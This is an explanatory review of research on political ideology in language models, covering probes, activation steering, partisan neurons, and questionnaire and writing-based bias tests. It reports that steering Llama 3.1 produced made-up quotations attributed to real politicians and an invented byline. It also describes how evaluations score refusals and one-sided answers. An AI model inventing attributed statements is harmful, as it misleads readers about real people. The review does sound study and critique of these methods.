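Kim and colleagues trained their probes only on Americans. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) trained new probes on the 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The training used scores that political scientists had computed from the members' votes with the same basic method as DW-NOMINATE. The prompts kept Kim and colleagues' wording except for the institution and the year. Nourji also tested Congresses from the same period, in case the models had learned less about earlier politicians.

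| Best head's correlation | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congress, 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| Reversing the letters of US names | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

The probes could predict European members' political leanings, but much less accurately than those of American members, and age did not explain the difference. Nourji suggests that English-language training data may mention European members less often, and that the European left–right scale may not match the American one.

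Nourji then ranked all the heads in each model by how well they predicted ideology. The rankings for the US Congress and the European Parliament were very similar, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. This suggests that a model uses the same heads for both, but it doesn't show that the heads encode both scales in the same way. A single head could encode the two scales in different directions, even at right angles to each other. Applying the American probe unchanged to the European members would test this directly.

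The shared prompt wording might also explain some of the similarity. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows that wording can greatly affect the direction found for a different property, whether a model detects that it is being tested. Noël put identical tasks inside 36 combinations of wording. Directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji tested several versions of the political prompt.

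### What else could the probe be reading?

The last row of Nourji's table comes from a control with no political content, in which the model had to reverse the letters of a US politician's name. Probes could still predict the politician's voting score, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77. In Llama-3.1, the correlation was slightly higher than for European members in the political prompt. Much of the signal therefore comes from the model recognising a name and from what it associates with that name. The head rankings from this task resembled the political ones less (0.48 to 0.62), so the political prompt seems to add something, though it also differs from the control in its wording and task.

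One obvious association is the politician's party. Zhang's 2026 thesis, which shares its main title with the earlier paper, notes that DW-NOMINATE correlates strongly with party identity. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and their scores don't overlap, which is nearly true of the modern Congress. A probe that detected only party, and ordered the members of each party at random, would have a Spearman correlation of 0.75. If its ordering within each party instead had a correlation of r with the real one, the overall correlation would be 0.75 + 0.25r. A perfect party detector would therefore match the best heads' 0.85 with a correlation of just 0.4 within each party.

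Measuring the correlation within each party would show how much the probes detect beyond party affiliation. Neither study reports this correlation, and Nourji lists controlling for party among the tests still needed.

The main worry with probes trained on text is that they could learn the vocabulary associated with a political leaning without representing any position on a policy. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models infer people's politics partly from words with no explicit political content, such as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) acknowledges this limit of probes and defines the study's direction as whatever separates Republican from Democratic tweets.

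### Control tasks and held-out data

Probes can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a model's activations. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's label.

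Selectivity is the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on parts of speech but also 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about the language model being probed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design, because giving each word a fixed random label makes the task unlike real language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

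Shuffling lawmakers' scores, as Kim and colleagues and Nourji did, shows that the luckiest of a thousand probes can reach a correlation of roughly 0.15 by chance. It can't rule out party or fame as explanations for a probe's success, because shuffling the scores breaks their link with those too. It also doesn't test memorisation, as Hewitt and Liang's control does, because each lawmaker appears only once and a probe can't memorise a random score in training and reuse it in the test. A closer equivalent of their control for political texts would give each speaker or topic a random side and check how easily a probe learned it.

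Researchers can also choose the test data so that a shortcut fails. If they hold out speakers, they test only on people absent from the training data, so a probe can't succeed by recognising someone's favourite phrases. If they hold out topics, they might train on taxes and immigration and test on abortion. A probe that has only learned that "tax relief" sounds conservative should then do badly.

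| Study | Held-out speakers | Held-out topics | Random labels | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Not applicable: prompts name no topic | Shuffled scores | News outlets, foreign parties, steering |
| Nourji | Yes | Not applicable: prompts name no topic | Shuffled scores | Name-only task, earlier Congresses |
| Hu and colleagues | Not applicable: GPT-4o wrote the statements | None reported | None reported | Questionnaire statements, steering |

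In the two studies of lawmakers, holding out speakers is a weaker test than it seems. A probe trained without Elizabeth Warren's activations can still place her correctly if the model associates her name with the Democratic Party, because the probe has learned from other Democrats how that association appears in the activations. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that the model encodes something broader than a list of politicians, because their probes also work on news outlets and can be used to steer essays on policy. But a direction for "sounds like a Democrat or a Republican" would explain these results about as well as a direction for ideology.

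### Other people's leanings

All these results show that a model can represent other people's political leanings, but they are not evidence that it has a leaning of its own. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the same probe on the same model gives a liberal value when the prompt names Elizabeth Warren and a conservative one when it names Rand Paul, because the model is imitating a different person.

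The value can switch between liberal and conservative within a single answer, depending on which side's arguments the text is presenting. When Mistral wrote an essay on immigration without being told to take a side, the probe gave liberal values to the passage on supporters' arguments and conservative values to the passage on opponents' arguments.

Averaging the probe values over many essays doesn't reveal the model's own position either. In essays written from neutral requests, Kim and colleagues' probes gave averages slightly on the conservative side of zero, from 0.048 for Vicuna to 0.143 for Mistral. Yet when the same models wrote unsteered statements beginning "I believe that", GPT-4o's ratings put all three on the liberal side of its scale. The two measurements used different prompts and different midpoints. Zero on the probe is the middle of a scale built from votes in Congress, while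 the midpoint of GPT-4o's scale is text rated neither liberal nor conservative. To find the model's own position, researchers have to make it choose a side and then look for activations that predict the choice.

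## Does the encoded leaning shape what the model writes?

A model could store a writer's political leaning without using it to write its own text, so researchers test for an effect by changing the activations and reading what the model writes. Kim and colleagues steered policy essays with an activation direction learned from politicians' names. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam learned the direction from political language instead.

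### A direction that separates the parties' tweets

Tam used 190,491 tweets that sitting members of the US Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. She ran each tweet through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with 32 layers, and recorded the activation at the last token. At every layer, she trained a logistic-regression probe to predict the member's party.

In the first five layers, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70, not far above guessing. It climbed to 0.89 by layer 13, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and then rose slowly to about 0.945. At layer 18, which Tam chose for steering, it was 0.945. Cross-validation, which tests each probe on tweets left out of its training, gave 0.935 for that layer. Tam does not report holding out whole members or topics, so the probe may partly rely on individual members' habits or each party's favourite subjects.

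Tam also split the layer-18 activations into 32,768 learned components, of which only 64 could be active at once. Of the ten components that best predicted party, five responded almost entirely to one party's tweets, on themes such as voting rights or attacks on the Biden administration. Another responded to heated rhetoric from both sides.

When Tam asked the model directly for each author's party, it was right only 64.4% of the time. She points out that many tweets contain no political clue, such as Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus". But the probe scored those tweets too. In a follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam reports the average and spread of each party's probe scores. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a cut-off at zero would correctly sort about 84% of an even mix of tweets from the two parties.

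Part of the remaining gap probably arises because the probe learned from thousands of labelled tweets which cues matter in this collection, while the model had only the question. The model may also name one party too often, which would lower its accuracy even if its activations ranked the tweets well.

### Why the trained probe beats the average difference

The simplest candidate for a partisan direction is the average Republican activation minus the average Democratic one. At layer 18, this mean difference had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap between 0.715 and 0.945 as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, but a gap like this can also appear when there is only one.

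Suppose each tweet's activation consisted of two numbers. The first is +1 for a Republican tweet or −1 for a Democratic one, plus an amount *t* that depends on the topic. The second is *t* alone. A Republican tweet with *t* = 3 has the activation (4, 3), and a Democratic tweet with *t* = 5 has (4, 5). The parties' averages differ only in the first number, so the mean difference gives these two tweets the same score. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts *t* and scores them +1 and −1. If *t* is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5, the mean difference has an AUC of 0.71 and the probe has an AUC of 1.

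Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the general rule. If Δμ is the mean difference and Σ describes how activations vary within each class, the best single direction for telling two bell-shaped classes with the same Σ apart is:

w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ discounts variation unrelated to the label, as subtracting *t* does in the example. Tam's gap is not unusual. In three recent chat models, including the one Tam used, Sadeghi and Becker's best probes for sentiment and truthfulness had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean differences had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89.

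The best direction for reading a property may be a poor one for changing it. In the example, pushing along (1, −1) alters the topic as much as the party. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between the probe and the mean difference, scaling the pushes so that each disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best direction for steering was always closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective.

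*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with trained probes, which pick up directions that help prediction but barely influence the output. Restricting probes to the more influential directions improved steering and lowered their median accuracy only slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Tam steered the model along the probe direction. If the text changes little, the model might still use party information that lies along another direction, while part of a large change might come from other properties that the steering disturbs.

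### Pushing the model left and right

Tam intervened in two ways. If *h* is the activation at layer 18 and ω is the probe direction scaled to length one, the rules are:

- **Ablation:** h′ = h − (h·ω)ω, which sets the partisan score to zero.
- **Amplification:** h′ = h + αω, where the size of α is 15% to 30% of the length of *h*. A positive α pushes towards the Republican side and a negative one towards the Democratic side.

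Layer 18 was a compromise between layer 14, where the partisan direction had only just become stable, and the last layer. The probe was slightly more accurate in the last layer, but a change there would pass through no later layers before the model produced its next token.

Tam tested the interventions on 150 openings about issues that divide the parties, such as health care and taxes. Sometimes the interventions reversed the stance of the model's text. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for "a more equitable and effective way" to provide care when Tam pushed it left, and with a prediction of "a nightmare for taxpayers" when she pushed it right. In other cases, the position stayed the same and the register changed. Both pushes on an opening about repealing Obamacare produced arguments against repeal, one as a quotation from a senior Democrat and the other as a list of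 medical associations.

Third, the model made up statements. It attributed the "nightmare" line to a real Republican congressman, and Tam could not find a source for statements of this kind, which appeared even with the gentlest push.

Steering also changed the model's answers to some questions that weren't openly political. When asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa, among others, when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy didn't differ in this way.

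Two of the five political examples in Tam's main table don't fit her description of these effects as systematic and predictable. When pushed rightward on Obamacare, the model argued against repeal, which most Republicans in Congress supported. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, it attacked the idea when pushed leftward and defended it as constitutional when pushed rightward, roughly the reverse of the parties' usual positions. Tam acknowledges in *The Neutral Mask* that pushes sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect, but she gives no count for the 150 prompts, so the failure rate is unknown.

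### Why ablation did not produce neutral text

Removing the direction did not always leave neutral text, which suggests that the direction doesn't carry all of the model's partisanship. With it removed, the model completed an opening about Bernie Sanders with a plain biographical description. But other text it generated called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care", and its text on repealing Obamacare still warned of a public health crisis.

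Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true. The model might have a left lean spread throughout its weights. That would fit the Obamacare answer but not the Medicare one, which leans right. Partisanship might occupy several dimensions, of which ablation removes only one. Or later layers might restore the signal from other information in the activations. A simple test of the last explanation would be to ablate at layer 18 and then train new probes on the layers after it.

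The difference between reading and steering directions suggests another explanation. In the two-number example, removing the direction (1, −1) replaces both numbers with their average. This leaves Republican tweets with t + 0.5 in each position and Democratic tweets with t − 0.5, so the parties still differ on average, and later layers could use that difference.

A score of zero may also be the wrong target. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam ran 84 prompts through the same chat model and found an average score of 0.169 on the Republican side, although the answers were balanced. The average Republican tweet scored 0.080 and the average Democratic tweet −0.086. Setting the score of a typical balanced answer to zero would therefore move it toward the Democratic side by about the distance between the two parties' average tweets. The score also responds to style. One component that raised it on almost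 every prompt was active on tweets with numbered points and formal citations, and those tweets happened to be mostly Republican.

Tam's examples also lack a baseline for judging the ablations, because they compare the ablated text with the two pushed versions but not with the model's ordinary completion.

*The Neutral Mask* provides further evidence that the score can change without a matching change in the text. Tam pushed the chat model along a single component associated with attacks on Biden. The strongest push moved the partisan score by 1.46, about nine times the gap between the parties' average tweet scores, but the answers she shows stayed balanced. The base model, before post-training, did turn partisan.

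Tam concludes that post-training cut the link between partisan directions and the chat model's text. But in the earlier study, pushes along the full direction changed the same model's text, so the link can't be completely broken. The pushes also differed in size, since at the same nominal strength the full direction moves the score by 12, eight times as far as the single component.

Neither study tested how models adapt to their users, although Tam presents the findings as evidence of this. The tweets came from politicians, the steering prompts gave no information about who was asking, and Tam added the partisan signal herself. To test this, researchers would need to vary what users reveal about themselves and measure whether the score and the answers change together.

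### One direction, three tasks

Even if a direction changes political essays, it may not affect every political task. Zhang tested this in three models with probes built by Kim and colleagues' method. The probes' weights θ served as the directions, and each steered attention head's output *x* became:

x + ασθ

Here σ is the head's usual standard deviation and α is the strength. Negative values of α push towards the liberal end of the congressional voting scale and positive values towards the conservative end. Zhang used seven strengths from −30 to 30 and steered between 8 and 96 heads.

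In the first task, the model judged whether each of 240 statements leaned liberal or conservative. The table shows how consistently its average judgement changed with the strength of the push. A value near −1 means that the model called steadily more statements conservative as it was pushed further left, and a value near 1 means that it called steadily more of them liberal.

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
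|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

A shift in the model's own reference point could explain the Llama-2 values. Zhang suggests that Llama-3.1 instead does not distinguish its own leaning from the text's. Neither account explains why the sign for Llama-3.1 changes when Zhang steers 32 heads instead of 16 or 64. Each value also comes from only seven averages and measures the consistency of a shift rather than its size, so a tiny but steady shift could score −1.

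In the voting task, the models predicted at almost every steering strength that a liberal would choose Joe Biden. For a conservative voter, steering Llama-2 to the right made it more likely to predict Biden, while the same steering moved Llama-3.1 towards Donald Trump. Zhang calls this effect weak and inconsistent in a 2026 thesis.

The last task, run only on Llama-2, was to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. GPT-5 judged the results. The rewrites moved left when Zhang steered left and right when Zhang steered right, although the instruction to be neutral stayed the same. One leftward rewrite of a statement on transgender students added a reference to "systemic oppression". But this test used only steering strengths of −30, 0 and 30, and Zhang had excluded ±30 from the voting task because it often produced incoherent text. The rightward rewrite of the same statement also became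 incoherent.

The evidence is therefore strongest that the encoded leaning affects how models describe and judge political text, and weak that it affects the votes they predict. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering attention heads produced consistent shifts in several languages and with paraphrased prompts, so the evidence isn't confined to English.

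### Neurons that spread a stance across topics

Training a model to take one side on one topic can also change its stance on others. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* looks for the cause in individual neurons, the units of the small network inside each layer.

The researchers trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four Llama and Qwen models on each of six topics: crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. They ran both versions on the same text and scored each neuron by how much its activation differed:

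S = √( Σ (a_right − a_left)² / N )

The sum covers all N tokens in the answers. For each topic, the researchers selected the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. They called neurons selected for all six topics "general political neurons", which made up about 4.35% of the total. They called the rest of the selected neurons, about 0.65% of the total, "topic-specific".

About 87% of the neurons on each topic's list were the same for every topic. These shared neurons could represent a general political leaning, or they could be neurons whose activations change under almost any further training. Repeating the procedure with models trained on two non-political writing styles would help distinguish between these explanations.

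To test the neurons' effect, the researchers recorded the neurons' activations in a right-trained model and copied them into the original model as it wrote. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each answer left or right, with no neutral option, so the zero point is an even split between the two labels. Copying the general neurons moved answers to the right on all six topics, while copying one topic's specific neurons moved answers mainly on that topic. The prompts asked for an answer with a political leaning, so this experiment doesn't show what the model would write without being asked to take a side.

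The researchers also froze the general neurons while training the model to lean right on one topic. In Llama-3.1-8B, this roughly halved the spread from crime to the other topics, from 0.847 to 0.433 on their measure, but barely reduced the spread from science, from 0.547 to 0.505. Averaged over the six topics, the spread fell by a third, from 0.63 to 0.42. The paper reports a reduction of about 20%, probably because the absolute drop is 0.207. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised the average slightly, to 0.69, and the model still learned the intended stance on its training topic.

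The freezing experiment is good evidence that these neurons help a newly trained stance spread from one topic to another. It does not establish whether the original model relied on them for its earlier stance.

### What a causal claim needs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a working steering vector as a control handle. Adding the direction changes the output, but the direction may mix several concepts, and the model may normally produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

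Even the claim that a direction can steer a model's answers needs a comparison with random directions, because some answers change under almost any steering. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying "I don't know" to factual questions. On questions where the models' wrong answers were unstable, steering with the mean difference raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points. Steering with a random direction that had the same effect on neutral text raised it by 1 to 9 points.

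A direction drawn at random from all possible directions may be a weak control, because activations may hardly vary along it. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore adds random directions drawn from the eight along which activations vary most. It also builds control vectors from the original data with the labels scrambled. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering had an average effect of 0.124, compared with 0.001 for a random push of the same length. Effects were also near zero for controls with shuffled labels and for controls that disrupted unrelated text as much as steering did.

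Researchers also need to steer at several strengths, to check that the effect grows steadily before the text breaks down, and to measure fluency separately. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steering towards anger produced near-nonsense that all three human raters still rated as clearly negative in tone. The tone ratings alone would have made the experiment look like a complete success.

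Finally, the outcome has to be a number that could have come out otherwise, such as the share of answers on each side according to judges who don't know how the researchers steered the model. The three political studies meet these standards unevenly:

| | Random control | Graded doses | Fluency check | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tam, *The Amplifying Mirror* | None reported | 15% to 30%, but no dose–response results | None reported | None: selected examples |
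| Zhang | None reported | Seven strengths for judging bias, five for voting, three for rewriting | Incoherence noted, not scored | Labels for all three tasks |
| Political neurons | Random neurons for freezing; none described for copying | Eight shares of frozen neurons; copying is all or nothing | Two automatic quality scores for freezing | Left–right labels from GPT-4o-mini |

The missing random control matters most for Tam's invented quotations. The names usually suited the side she was pushing towards, which a random push would be unlikely to produce. But one ablated completion also contained an invented newspaper byline, even though Tam had not pushed the model towards either party. Disturbing the model at layer 18 may therefore cause it to invent sources, while the partisan direction mainly affects whom it quotes.

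## How is a model's stance measured from its answers?

Steering experiments and any claim that a model leans left or right both depend on scoring the text the model produces. Researchers score answers to political questionnaires, voting-advice statements and opinion surveys, as well as longer pieces of writing and responses to opposing requests. These methods define neutrality differently, so the same model can look partisan on one and neutral on another.

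### Political questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Each proposition has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to 10.

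The quiz's owners don't publish the weights, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them almost exactly by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Only 18 propositions affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Changing one answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average, or the social score by 0.47. The economic score is noisy because it depends on fewer, more heavily weighted propositions. If a model picked answers at random, its economic scores would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a single result of −1.5 is weak evidence of an economic stance.

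A model that answers at random scores near the centre of the compass on average. So does a model that always picks the first option, if researchers vary the order of the options. Debevc and colleagues therefore warn against reading a central score as centrism, especially in the smallest models.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, 10 of which used prompts designed to force a choice. When they didn't force a choice, five of the ten models they tested gave at most one valid answer to the 62 propositions. A Mistral model chose an option most often, but still only 76% of the time.

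In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side and only 6 declined to answer. Forcing a choice therefore often makes the model take a side when it would otherwise have discussed both.

Small changes in wording also shifted the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition moved its score from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). For both GPT-3.5 and Mistral, the two most distant results were farther apart than the quiz's own placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions.

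The researchers then asked the models to write a blog post or opinion piece that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in the written pieces. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encourages agreement regardless of the proposition.

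*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent and practical way to compare many models, and cites a finding that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this, because both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass under all ten wordings. But agreement between questionnaires doesn't address the objection to forced choices if every questionnaire requires one.

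Debevc and colleagues address the wording problem by averaging over 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other features. Most of the eight models they tested still leaned libertarian-left on average. The averaged score is a more dependable measure of how a model answers the quiz, but it is weak evidence of what the model writes outside the quiz.

### Voting-advice statements

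Before an election, voting-advice websites ask people whether they agree with a list of policy statements, then match them with parties that have answered the same list. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) collected 239 of these statements from seven European countries. Researchers can compare a model's answers with those of real parties instead of relying on a quiz designer's view of which answers are left-wing.

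The full set of tests varies each statement in three ways:

- **Six wordings:** the original, three paraphrases, a negation that adds a word like "not", and an inversion that reverses the meaning without one.
- **Twelve instructions:** six ways of asking for a judgement, each with the two answer options in both orders.
- **Thirty samples:** repeated answers to the same prompt, because a model's answers vary.

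This makes 6 × 12 × 30 = 2,160 answers per statement. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, turn them into a score for each of eight policy issues, such as a larger welfare state:

stance = (1/n) Σ a·r

The sum covers the n statements on the issue that the model answered. The value of *a* is 1 if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. The model's response, *r*, ranges from −1 (disagree) to 1 (agree). If a model supported free childcare in 1,620 of the 2,160 answers and opposed it in the other 540, its response would be (1,620 − 540) / 2,160 = 0.5.

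A score near zero is hard to interpret. For example, a model might respond to a statement and its negation, with each answer counting as +1 if it supports free childcare and −1 if it opposes it.

| Model | "Childcare should be free" | "Childcare should not be free" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent supporter | Agrees: +1 | Disagrees: +1 | 1 |
| Consistent opponent | Disagrees: −1 | Agrees: −1 | −1 |
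| Agrees with everything | Agrees: +1 | Agrees: −1 | 0 |
| Answers at random | 0 on average | 0 on average | 0 |

Neither of the models that score zero is centrist. A centrist might want free childcare for poorer families only, but can't express that view by agreeing or disagreeing. The full set of six wordings also doesn't cancel out a habit of agreeing, because four support the proposal and only two reverse it. If all six count equally, a model that agrees with everything scores (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33, which looks like mild support.

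In the 2024 study, Ceron and colleagues had six students answer 50 of the statements in four versions. They measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative when answers tend to reverse. On paraphrases, Llama-2 70B was almost as consistent as the students (0.89 against 0.90). On negations, where a consistent respondent should switch sides, it reversed its answers less reliably than the students did (−0.36 against −0.69), and no other model did better.

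The study therefore scores only statements on which a model's answers pass every test. The answers must stay the same when the statement is paraphrased or the options are swapped, and reverse when the statement is negated or inverted. They must also clearly favour one side across the 30 samples. For example, 24 "agree" answers out of 30 would pass, but 20 would be too close to an even split.

Ceron and colleagues also simulated a model that agreed with every statement. It matched left-wing and centrist parties more often than right-wing ones, because the right-wing parties had agreed with fewer of the statements. A model could therefore look left-wing just because it tends to agree. To rule this out, the researchers scored the real models' agreements and disagreements separately, and found that the models were closest to left-wing parties on both.

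This is stronger evidence of a left lean than a single quiz score, but the lean didn't hold on every issue. The larger models favoured environmental protection and social welfare, but they also supported law-and-order policies usually associated with the right, and took no clear position on migration. The method leaves out every statement a model answered inconsistently, and it can't record a neutral answer because it offers only two choices.

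### Comparison with opinion surveys

Survey questions let researchers compare a model with the public instead of with political parties. Ceron and colleagues describe a common method that treats the probabilities a model gives to the answer options as its distribution of opinion. Researchers can then compare this distribution with the shares of people who chose each option in surveys such as those of the Pew Research Center.

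Suppose 55% of a country's adults support the city-centre charge and 45% oppose it. A model that puts 95% of its probability on "support" favours the majority view but leaves at most 5% for the view held by 45% of adults. A 55/45 split would match public opinion exactly, although each user who asks for a choice would still get only one side.

The comparison also depends on which population the researchers choose, since a model that matches Americans may not match Poles. Option order can affect the probabilities, so some researchers shuffle the options. Because these surveys use fixed options, the objection about artificial choices applies to them too.

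### Writing tasks

Röttger and several of his co-authors responded to their own criticism with *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), a test based on how people use chatbots. They searched 1.77 million opening messages from real conversations for political issues and requests for writing help, and ended up with 212 issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about" followed by an issue. Each issue appears in neutral form ("capitalism"), positive form ("capitalism being good") and negative form ("capitalism being bad"), for a total of about 2.49 million prompts.

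The researchers used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt from eight models released by late 2024. An LLM judge, Llama-3.1 70B, labelled every answer on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, with a separate label for refusals. A model had a default stance on an issue if at least half of its answers to the neutral prompts received the same label.

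By this measure, GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues. The stance was neutral on 69 of these, including the ethics of abortion, and favourable or unfavourable on the other 111. Some of these stances are uncontroversial, since the issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust, but the model also wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans.

The positive and negative prompts test whether a model will write what the user asks for. GPT-4o-mini consistently took the requested side on 167 issues when asked to be positive and on 197 when asked to be negative. It often added a point for the other side. It wrote purely negative texts on request less often for issues where its answers to neutral prompts were more one-sidedly favourable (a correlation of −0.65).

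To measure partisanship, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with US users of the voting website iSideWith on 20 issues. For both voters and model answers, they subtracted the share opposed from the share in favour, which gives a score from −1 to 1. On average, the models' scores were about 0.3 from those of Democratic voters and 0.8 from those of Republican voters. On the death penalty, the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47, while Democrats scored −0.04. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues, but more extreme than both parties' voters on 10.

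As with the voting-advice score, a score of zero is ambiguous in this comparison. A model that wrote only balanced essays about the death penalty would score 0 and match Democratic voters almost perfectly, although those voters are evenly split and the essays take no side. The 20 issues also may not represent US politics as a whole, and iSideWith's users are volunteers.

IssueBench addresses the main objections to questionnaires, because its requests are realistic, their wording varies widely and models can give neutral answers. Its results still apply only to writing help in English. The name of an issue can also determine the result. For example, "helping the homeless" was one of the issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most favourable, but few people oppose it, and the political disagreement is about how to do it.

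Other studies of open-ended writing look for signs of political leaning without measuring stance on a named issue. Rozado compared three such measures with questionnaires in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank. He counted how often the models used phrases typical of each party's speeches in Congress, had GPT-4o-mini classify their policy recommendations, and measured the tone of their writing about 290 public figures.

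All four methods put the chat models left of centre. Base models looked centrist on the questionnaires but slightly left-leaning on the other three measures. Rozado suggests that the base models' incoherent answers to the questionnaires may explain the difference. He also acknowledges that the phrase count could make models look left-leaning simply because Democrats' typical phrases, such as "health insurance", are more common in everyday English than Republicans', such as "balanced budget".

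### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which describes an evaluation with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The evaluation followed a US executive order in July that aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government use, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

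GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

OpenAI gives worst-case bias scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias. Charged prompts produced more, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect.

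These scores measure the amount of bias but not its direction, so a model that flattered both sides equally could score as badly as one that always favoured the left. The liberal and conservative prompts on a topic also ask different questions. On the border, the charged liberal prompt asks why the US funds "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one asks why it doesn't use the military. Part of the difference in scores between liberal and conservative prompts could therefore come from the particular questions chosen. Even OpenAI's own reference answers don't score zero, so the lowest achievable score is unclear.

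OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that a tenth of the political responses were biased.

Anthropic published its own evaluation, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a month later. It uses paired prompts, such as requests to argue for the Democratic and the Republican approach to health care. The 1,350 pairs cover nine types of task on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately records whether answers mention opposing views and whether the model being tested refuses.

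Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which told them to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably affect the results, so they may explain part of the gap between Claude and GPT-5.

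The models ranked differently on the other two measures. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46% of its answers and Grok 4 in 34%, yet Grok scored slightly higher on even-handedness. A model can be even-handed by writing two equally one-sided essays, which don't show its default stance. The test also covers mainly US politics and uses only one answer to each prompt.

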